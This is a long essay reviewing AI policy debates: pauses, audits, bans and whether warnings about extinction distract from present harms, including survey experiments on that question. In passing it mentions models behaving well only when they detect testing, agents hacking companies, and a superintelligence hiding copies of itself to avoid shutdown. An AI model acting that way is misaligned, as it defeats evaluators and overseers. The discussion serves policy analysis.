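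Mika Lauhde, head of technology at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the argument about criminals in *Could fear of AI pose the biggest risk of all to humanity?*, a 2023 article for the World Economic Forum. An earlier version had appeared in the magazine of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Lauhde pointed out that a 2021 draft EU law required training data to be "free from error". MIT researchers had found errors in an average of 3.4% of entries across ten major data sets, so hardly any developer could have complied. Meanwhile, hackers were using AI to guess passwords and make illegal robocalls without having to think about certification or testing. Lauhde wanted to build just enough trust in AI to prevent regulation that would let criminals pull ahead.

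The draft EU rule is a good example of an unworkable standard, though the law the EU adopted in 2024 requires error-free data only as far as possible. Lauhde offers no evidence that regulation has slowed people who defend computer networks. These defenders and the criminals they face also depend on some of the same technology. When a criminal uses a commercial model, the developer's safeguards restrict him too, which is why Amodei argues that the danger of misuse depends on those safeguards and on how developers test them.

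Hilliard and her co-authors make an academic case for reassurance. They describe the response to AI as "mass hysteria" and worry that fear keeps people from understanding the technology and helping to shape it. As evidence that the threat is low, they cite a survey in which AI experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 3%, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. But even the lower figure is 38,000 times Price's crude limit of one in 10 million, so someone could accept both forecasts and still favour restraint. Hilliard and her co-authors still want companies to monitor their systems and the public to learn more about what AI can and cannot do.

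In a commentary on the November 2026 midterm elections, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, focused on bad laws and lost investment. It noted that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat in 2024, but that AI's effect on that year's elections was underwhelming. Cato now expects the urge to "do something" about chatbots and children to produce laws that endanger free expression and privacy. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in two sessions, and one state's rules on building models could in practice govern the whole country.

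Cato also warns that opposition to data centres may drive investment elsewhere, and mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but it does not show that American opposition caused Google's decision. The false alarm about elections is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. It is less relevant to loss of control, because an agent can break into a company's computers without persuading voters.

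President Donald Trump refused to slow down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Cato says the White House favours light regulation, and self-regulation by companies, to give American firms the chance to lead the world. Amodei nevertheless credits the administration with two precautions, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and an accord that encourages companies to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

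Supporters of a ban deny that the first country to build superintelligent agents would win anything. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, argued alongside *How to not build AGI* (2025) that such agents would take power from their makers instead of giving it to them. But if he is wrong and the makers stay in control, Trump's argument has real force, because a rival government could use a lead in AI to dominate others.

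The dispute over reassurance depends mainly on how large the danger is. Most advocates of restraint could agree that hasty laws are often bad and that slowing down has drawbacks. They would accept those drawbacks to avoid a substantial chance of catastrophe, but would have little reason to if the chance were negligible. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) falls between restraint and reassurance. Its two authors, long-standing critics of environmental alarm, distrust numerical estimates of doom and see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. They still think software can do terrible damage without a will of its own, and they expect the necessary precautions to be more familiar and less sweeping than either camp supposes.

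### A pause that ends when designers meet a standard

A policy can combine restraint with safer design if the restraint ends once design has improved enough. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme for the leading developers. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if they find any, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. In the weakest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the intermediate versions, they sign an agreement to pause, or they let one auditor test all their models and all pause if any model fails. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

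Under a scheme like this, companies would have a commercial reason to spend money on safer design, because doing so could shorten the pause. Amodei's rule on capability levels works similarly. The 2025 statement works this way only in part, because engineers might persuade scientists that superintelligence was safe and still fail to win the public's consent.

It is hard to decide when a system has met the safety standard for ending a pause. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, AI Futures Project researchers quoted in Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. A model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested could pass, ending the pause too early. If regulators demanded proof that no engineer could supply, the pause would become a permanent ban. People who agree on a pause with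 a safety condition may therefore still disagree about when it should end.

### Competition for the same political support

Every camp could use the incidents of 2026 to argue its case. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the reports of agents hacking companies a "warning shot". Sanders and Casar introduced their ban the same month. A politician whose voters are worried about AI can respond by requiring audits or supporting a ban, and may feel that either is enough.

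Advocates of a ban fear that the milder response will use up support for a stronger one. Westover and Sheffield warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He said the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also promised to make the legislation one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying in the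 next Congress will be a fair test of Bullock's prediction.

Amodei thinks a careful company does more good if it keeps building. He says that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts talented staff, competitors copy it, and that this influence is greatest when Anthropic is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz agrees that companies copy one another's practices, but he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the influence justifies speeding up the field.

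Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders have backed calls for AI legislation, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly. Amodei's rule on capability levels might attract votes from several camps. Supporters of a ban could back it hoping for a low level, and companies could back it expecting a high one. Their alliance would come under strain once an agency had to set the level.

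## The argument that long-range worry is a distraction, and the reply

Audits, pauses and bans compete for the support of the same worried voters. Some researchers think the people AI already harms will lose whichever policy wins, because the debate is mostly about systems nobody has built yet. Crawford and Calo put forward this distraction claim in 2016, and these researchers have since made it more detailed.

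Critics now describe at least five ways in which talk of extinction could hurt work on present harms. It could use up people's attention, redirect money or fill lawmakers' time. It could let companies choose which risks the public discusses. It could also make AI sound so powerful that investors put more money into it. Each claim needs different evidence, so answering one may not answer the others.

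### How one fear could push out another

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most complete version of the distraction argument. The four AI researchers accept that a superintelligent system could in principle kill everyone, and they want some research on that possibility to continue. They object to making the risk a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's statement had asked seven weeks earlier.

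They argue that people and institutions can attend to only so many things at once. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on one subject. A danger as severe as extinction could easily become that subject, however unlikely it is.

Richards and colleagues add that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known risks, but "the converse is not true", because work on present harms also protects people later. For instance, teaching people to recognise manipulation by today's chatbots would make it harder for a future system to talk them into building power plants for it. Guessing at the tactics of a superintelligence gives regulators nothing to act on now. Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of extinction seriously, agree that fixing present problems could help prevent it.

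Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that quarrels over smaller issues have derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. They also worry that fixing each visible fault will make it easier for a company to keep building. Both complaints rest on plausible but unmeasured guesses about how people behave.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues describe a different mechanism, which they set out in full in the Journal of Medical Ethics. They think that catastrophe "sells too well", and that invented facts in a chatbot's answer, or a loss of privacy, look trifling beside the end of humanity. On this account, people might hear as much about biased software as before but care less, because they are comparing it with something worse. Hoes and Gilardi tested this directly in experiments.

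Other critics argue mainly from the certainty of present harms. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, wrote that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". She pointed out that a self-driving car that fails to track pedestrians can kill someone without being superintelligent. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography among the dangers of products already on sale. They wanted regulators to rely on research into such harms and dismissed much of the writing on existential risk as glorified press releases.

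### Money, careers and legislation

The distraction argument also applies to money, which is easier to measure than attention. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to a large meteor strike, which has happened before and could happen again. Governments spend relatively little on preventing such strikes because they are improbable, and put more into problems such as the transition to clean energy. Jecker and colleagues add that catastrophic predictions steer investors towards philosophers who study AI's future threats.

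The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme used money from Elon Musk to pay for research on long-range AI risk at Nick Bostrom's centre in Oxford, but nothing suggests that Musk would otherwise have given the money to people studying biased software. Critics need an example of a donor who moved money from work on present harms to work on long-range risk.

Long-range worry could divert careers as well as grants, and the careers may matter as much. Price cites a July 2023 Washington Post article about how Stanford and other elite universities "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". But some of the students drawn to AI risk might otherwise have gone into finance rather than into work on bias or fraud.

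Lawmakers' time is scarce too, and Richards and colleagues add that a law written for one danger can obstruct work on another. Restricting the open release of AI models to stop one from escaping human control might make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias and easier for a few companies to form a monopoly. Researchers who had to fill in a questionnaire about extinction might spend less time checking whether their results were reproducible. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, raised a similar worry about regulation in June 2023, when she likened the talk of extinction to a ghost story.

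The critics' point about open release is one of their best because it doesn't depend on attention being limited. A legislature with unlimited time would still have to decide whether to permit open release.

### What companies might gain from alarm

Several critics believe that the distraction benefits the companies that build AI. In a June 2023 editorial quoted by Price, Nature compared the talk of doom to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors thought such talk encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, they also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion and that governments were being drawn into a race to develop AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that political leaders benefit too, since a distant threat draws attention from their failure to deal with existing problems.

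Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, said in the same month that the people warning about extinction were often those putting large sums into AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who moved so quickly from praising the technology to fearing it. The University of Washington's press release about the paper by Jecker and colleagues, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, accuses industry leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the global debate.

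Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had already responded to the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. In a statement that DAIR published (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals, and blamed longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today.

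Critics of long-range worry object to hype partly because it works as advertising. A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors the product is extraordinarily powerful. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, trace such exaggeration to the 1950s, when the mathematician John McCarthy needed an attractive name for a summer workshop and called its subject "artificial intelligence".

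If the warnings do attract investment, they could increase present harms without distracting anyone. More money would mean more systems in use, so a regulator who paid as much attention as before would have more cases to handle.

Some critics claim that alarm weakens regulation, while people who argue for reassurance assume that it produces too many rules. Both could be partly right if fear led to strict rules about distant dangers and weak ones about existing products. But critics who say that alarm protects companies from regulation in general have to explain why Amodei and Altman's industry now faces calls for a ban.

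Some companies have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. If talk of extinction were reliably good for business, these companies would have had less reason to discourage it.

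### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues put the critics' case into a form that people could check. One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on long-range risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Both therefore have a professional interest in whether long-range worry is judged a distraction. These connections are a reason to check the evidence, though they don't show that either argument is wrong.

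The reconstruction starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The linking premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

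Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction was responsible. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success could have both attracted investors and frightened people. This is a good reason not to infer a cause from the timing, but it doesn't show that warnings had no effect. Elon Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI a year after calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A critic could argue that fear helped create one of the companies that later attracted this investment.

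On the influence of executives, Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. They add that powerful industries have long dominated debates about their own regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. That history shows that executives didn't need talk of extinction to be heard. The list of signatories is weaker evidence, because people can sign a statement without having access to ministers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they blame ordinary commercial incentives.

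Swoboda and colleagues are less successful in answering the charge that companies choose which risks people discuss. They note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But Google was responding to a public scandal, so the episode is weak evidence of what companies prefer to discuss when they have a choice. The paper also cites whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting risks to regulators. A company could do that and still talk freely about distant dangers, and Gebru would probably expect it to. The examples of Clegg and Gomez are better evidence for Swoboda and colleagues' position.

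Their evidence about lawmakers is stronger. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He argued that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the claim that leaders had abandoned present harms, but those harms may still have lost some attention, since legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. The veto is also dated evidence, because three states have since passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

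Swoboda and colleagues also reject the linking premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede that companies could cause "some" distraction by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down existing harm. But they think this would be risky for the companies, since it might frighten the public into demanding immediate regulation. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That fairly describes the evidence critics had offered by early 2025, though the claim could still be true.

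The reconstruction also leaves out the critics' most direct argument. All four effects concern money for the industry, executives, companies or politicians. Richards and colleagues mainly worry that researchers, regulators and the public have limited attention, and Jecker and colleagues worry that a large danger makes smaller ones look trivial. Both could be right even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction, so disproving all four effects would not disprove the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues discuss limited attention only briefly, under the linking premise.

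### The arithmetic of a growing budget

"Not zero-sum" can mean that present harms lose nothing, or only that they lose less than long-range risk gains. Suppose that everyone who works on the risks of AI spends 100 units a year, with 80 going to present harms and 20 to long-range risk. After a wave of warnings, the share for present harms falls to 60%. If the new total is T, present harms receive 0.6 × T, and they lose only if:

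0.6 × T < 80, which means T < 133⅓

If the share going to present harms falls from 80% to 60% while the total grows from 100 units to 120, present harms receive 72 units, eight fewer than before. If the total grows to 150 instead, they receive 90, ten more than before. A falling share alone therefore does not show that present harms receive less.

A defender can't refute the claim by pointing to the ten extra units either, because spending on present harms might have grown by more without the warnings. The table compares two possible versions of the same year.

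| | Total | Present harms | Long-range risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the warnings | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Same later year without warnings, slow growth | 105 | 84 | 21 |
| Same later year without warnings, fast growth | 125 | 100 | 25 |

With slow growth, the warnings increased spending on present harms by six units, but with fast growth they reduced it by ten. The spending records are identical in both cases, because nobody can observe the year without warnings. The warnings made no difference to present harms if total spending without them would have been 112.5 units, since 80% of that is 90.

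In the fast-growth case, the warnings added 35 units to funding for long-range risk and took ten from present harms. About 29% of the gain therefore came from funding for present harms, and the rest was new money. The budget was not zero-sum, but the critics would still be right that the warnings cost present harms money.

Swoboda and colleagues cite the writer Erich Grunewald's evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew while fear of extinction was rising. But they also say that ChatGPT made people much more interested in AI. If so, present harms might have attracted extra attention without the warnings about extinction, perhaps even more than they got. If ChatGPT, rather than the warnings, explains the investment boom, it is also harder to credit the warnings with the growth in concern about present harms.

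A fall in spending on present harms would not prove the critics right either. Suppose that this spending starts at 80 units out of a total of 100, and that without the warnings a recession would cut the total to 70, leaving 56 for present harms. If the warnings kept the total at 100 and present harms received 60% of it, spending on them would fall from 80 to 60, but it would still be four units higher than it would have been without the warnings.

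The same calculation gives a worse result for present harms when the resource is lawmakers' time. A legislature can't easily lengthen its session by half, so the total stays near 100 units, and the time spent on present harms falls by about 20 units when its share drops from 80% to 60%. The loss is smaller if some of the time serves both purposes. If half of the 40 units spent on long-range risk went to measures that also reduced present harms, such as a duty to report serious incidents, present harms would still receive 60 + 20 = 80 units.

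Finally, the amount of harm may change. If AI caused twice as much damage in the later year, 90 units would be much less adequate than 80 had been, whoever was to blame.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

Price answers the Nature editorial differently, arguing that extinction deserves attention even if it is unlikely. He and the historian Matthew Connelly had made an earlier version of this argument within weeks of the editorial, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023).

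Price's argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk to the whole species would do so much harm that anyone who wants to dismiss it needs an exceptionally good case. Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to make one, given that leading AI scientists were among those raising the alarm.

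Price illustrates the danger with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets recommended a delay, warning that cold weather could damage the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the booster engineers had designed the parts that failed, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that worry him.

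Richards and colleagues think this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. They find this absurd, and say that anyone who accepted it would want to stop all AI research at once. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* had put a similar challenge to signatories of the 2023 statement.

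The comparison with Pascal doesn't fit Price's argument well, because he doesn't rely on an infinite loss. Eight billion deaths is a finite number, and Price says the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would imply an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but give no number. To show that it is like the risks people can safely ignore, they would need to defend a probability much lower than 0.38%.

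But Price's rule requires only that somebody monitor the danger. It doesn't determine how much to spend, which also depends on what the spending would achieve. A programme that reduced the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 expected lives, but one that had no effect would save none, however large the risk. Richards and colleagues already support some research into unlikely extinction events, so the rule is a stronger objection to Nature's demand to "stop talking" than to their position.

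It also does not answer the distraction claim, because a risk can fully deserve attention and still take that attention from something else. In the same way, an emergency room that admits every patient with chest pain has fewer beds for patients with broken legs.

### Whether long-range work can wait

Richards and colleagues think society will get plenty of warning before AI becomes an existential threat, which would leave time to deal with present harms first. AI systems depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be visible, and people could intervene at any of them. They could also refuse to give an AI system control of weapons.

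Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underestimates a superintelligence, which by definition would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into computer systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about stopping such a system before anyone builds it, but developers would have to recognise what they were about to build, and new abilities have often surprised them. Developers would also have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

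The reply is persuasive about hacking, especially since the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but less so about supplies. A system with a lot of money would still need people to mine copper and repair power lines, unless it could persuade them to build machines to do that work.

Even if the warning signs are visible, researchers may need to start before they appear. If learning to control a superintelligence takes ten years and the signs come three years before one is built, the research has to begin seven years before the first sign. Critics who want to wait therefore have to show that the research would be quick or that doing it now would be useless.

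Swoboda and colleagues also examine the idea that existential risk needs little work of its own. On this view, AI could destroy humanity only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness, malice or belief in hype. People already have good reasons to correct these failings, and doing so would also remove the existential danger. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent many serious harms. But someone has to work out which mistakes could be fatal, and that may require studying the doomsday scenarios critics want to set aside.

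### When worries compete

The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote an article in 2021 about the damage AI was already doing, including its use by authoritarian governments. He concluded that people should recognise these costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He compared this reasoning to arguing that climate change is causing hurricanes and wildfires now, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

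Alexander is right that a present harm is no evidence against a future one, but most critics don't claim that it is. Richards and colleagues give separate reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, and then argue that worry about it competes with other concerns.

Alexander also asked when such competition happens. He made up pairs of worries, such as nuclear war and the civil war in Ethiopia at the time, and found that hardly anyone tells people to worry about one instead of the other. Some readers disagreed because they had heard people say that donors should help the poor in Africa instead of the poor in America. That advice makes sense because a donor has a fixed sum to give, whereas students talking late at night can worry about both wars.

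Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. Hearing about one danger of a technology is unlikely to make people less afraid of its other dangers. He makes an exception for politics, where an opponent can ignore the best arguments on a list and attack the weakest. He also thinks that concern about present harms has hurt the case for taking extinction risk seriously. In his account, the word "safety" became associated with issues such as bias, which made it so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials who would otherwise have listened to arguments about extinction stopped listening.

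Mowshowitz reverses the distraction claim, suggesting that concern about present harms can draw attention away from long-range risks. His evidence is his own impressions. If he is right, the two concerns do not always support each other, though he says they usually do. Richards and colleagues take the opposite side, but they agree with him that remedies can conflict. Mowshowitz gives the example of measures against the concentration of power, which can make it harder to prevent a loss of control.

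Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that the quarrel is really about whose views the public respects. He notes that nobody calls police incompetence a distraction from police corruption. A newspaper that finds readers for one will probably print more about the other and less about something unrelated, such as property prices. The same people also tend to campaign about both problems. With AI, the people best known for warning about extinction are often opponents of those best known for exposing present harms. When a government acts on extinction risk, it raises the standing of those who warned about it, and journalists may then ask them about other subjects. Their opponents and the causes those opponents defend lose influence.

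Byrnes offers this as a guess, and it is hard to test because people may not recognise their own motives. One reader answered with another story about the police, in which a reformer has spent years exposing corruption and finds that journalists now want to discuss whether demons have possessed the officers. She would call the demons a distraction because she doesn't believe in them, whether or not she cared about her own standing. Many critics call extinction by AI a distraction for much the same reason.

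Even if Byrnes's explanation is correct, the critics could still be right. If invitations to advise ministers go to people who have little interest in biased software, present harms get less attention from government, whatever the critics' motives. Byrnes advises people who fear extinction to stop presenting the two concerns as alternatives. They would give up little by doing so, and it might reduce the hostility.

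After collecting evidence on the distraction claim, Grunewald came to think that both sides should instead discuss how likely and how severe the risks are. If they agreed about that, he argued, the dispute over distraction would disappear. Much of it would, since someone who thinks extinction is impossible will regard even new money spent on preventing it as wasted. But people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether a speech on extinction helps or hurts a bill on fraud.

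### Critics who changed their minds, and critics who did not

Arvind Narayanan wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with two co-authors and later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments prompted him to say so, but he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

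In January 2026 Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She joked that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In May she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports.

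Bender and Narayanan are partly discussing different things. Bender's remarks concern what companies try to do, and a company can try to distract people without succeeding. Narayanan was judging whether people had been distracted. He considered individuals and the groups that campaign for policies separately, and thought neither had been distracted. He said that since Biden's executive order, campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

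## Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments that prompted Narayanan to speak up. They tested one form of the distraction claim, that reading warnings of catastrophe makes people less concerned about the harm AI does today. Psychologists who study climate change had argued about a similar idea for years, and their work covers some of what the Zurich experiments leave out.

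### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

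Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They came to think this wording mixed two ideas. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

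They reported the results as regression coefficients, which in this design are differences between group averages. A coefficient of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 means that people who read about catastrophe gave ratings 0.28 points higher on average than people who read nothing. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 of every 100 people moved up one point and the rest didn't change their rating. The same coefficient is a smaller effect on a scale from 1 to 10, which has nine steps between its ends instead of four.

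Each coefficient has a P-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a P-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, so three or four would probably pass that test by chance. They therefore also reported stricter, adjusted P-values. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

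| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
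| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In June, when participants answered all three questions, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be worse than misinformation. Many of them may not have been picturing extinction.

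### The result in the critics' favour

One result in the table supports the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. This is the largest difference on any of the ten-point scales, and its adjusted P-value is only just above the usual threshold for significance.

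It appears on the impact question, which is about how much a harm would matter, and some critics would expect it there. Jecker and colleagues argued that a privacy breach looks trifling beside the end of humanity.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to repeat this result, but it did not recur. They had more participants this time, and each participant rated every statement about immediate harm instead of one drawn at random. The estimate was a rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points either way, so the June data fit anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, but not a fall of 0.42. By the same calculation, the data for the other two ten-point ratings of immediate harm also fit poorly with a fall of more than 0.2.

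A small reduction is still possible, since the May and June estimates average to a fall of about 0.16. Half of the May participants were British but none of the June participants were, so the June test would have missed an effect confined to Britain.

The article's title says that warnings about existential risk "do not distract", and Hoes and Gilardi repeat the claim in their introduction. At the end of their results, they report more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

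Her own views probably didn't produce the finding. When she announced the article online, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomed the result, called the phrase inappropriate and took it as a sign that any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

### What five headlines can't show

The control group read nothing during the experiment, but its members had lived through 2023, when newspapers widely reported warnings of extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many. If the debate of 2023 had already made the public care less about biased software, all four groups would have started from that lower level, and comparing them would not have revealed the drop.

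Hoes and Gilardi also chose extra headlines for each person to read, so their experiment can't detect what happens when one story replaces another. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about wrongful arrests to make room. Readers would then worry less about wrongful arrests because they never heard of them.

Rating risks also doesn't require participants to give anything up. Someone can rate every danger a nine, but can't give the same 100 dollars to every charity. The researchers also asked participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but in their article they use the ratings to test the distraction claim.

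The samples had a balance of men and women and of political views, but people who answer surveys for money online may differ from the public in other ways, such as how much they already know about AI. The data are also from 2024, when a reader could dismiss a rogue AI as fiction. The same headline might frighten people more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody can tell from the 2024 data whether the extra fear would displace other worries or add to them.

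A longer exposure to warnings of catastrophe would be a tougher test. In March 2026, researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that afterwards the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. The questions covered how probable that outcome was, how confident people felt and how high a priority it should be, so they don't show whether anyone left less concerned about jobs or bias. People who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical.

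Extinction may seem too remote to most people to displace much of their concern about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in extinction scenarios that connects with their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes the team's test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The test did not measure whether one message weakened another.

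### The finite pool of worry

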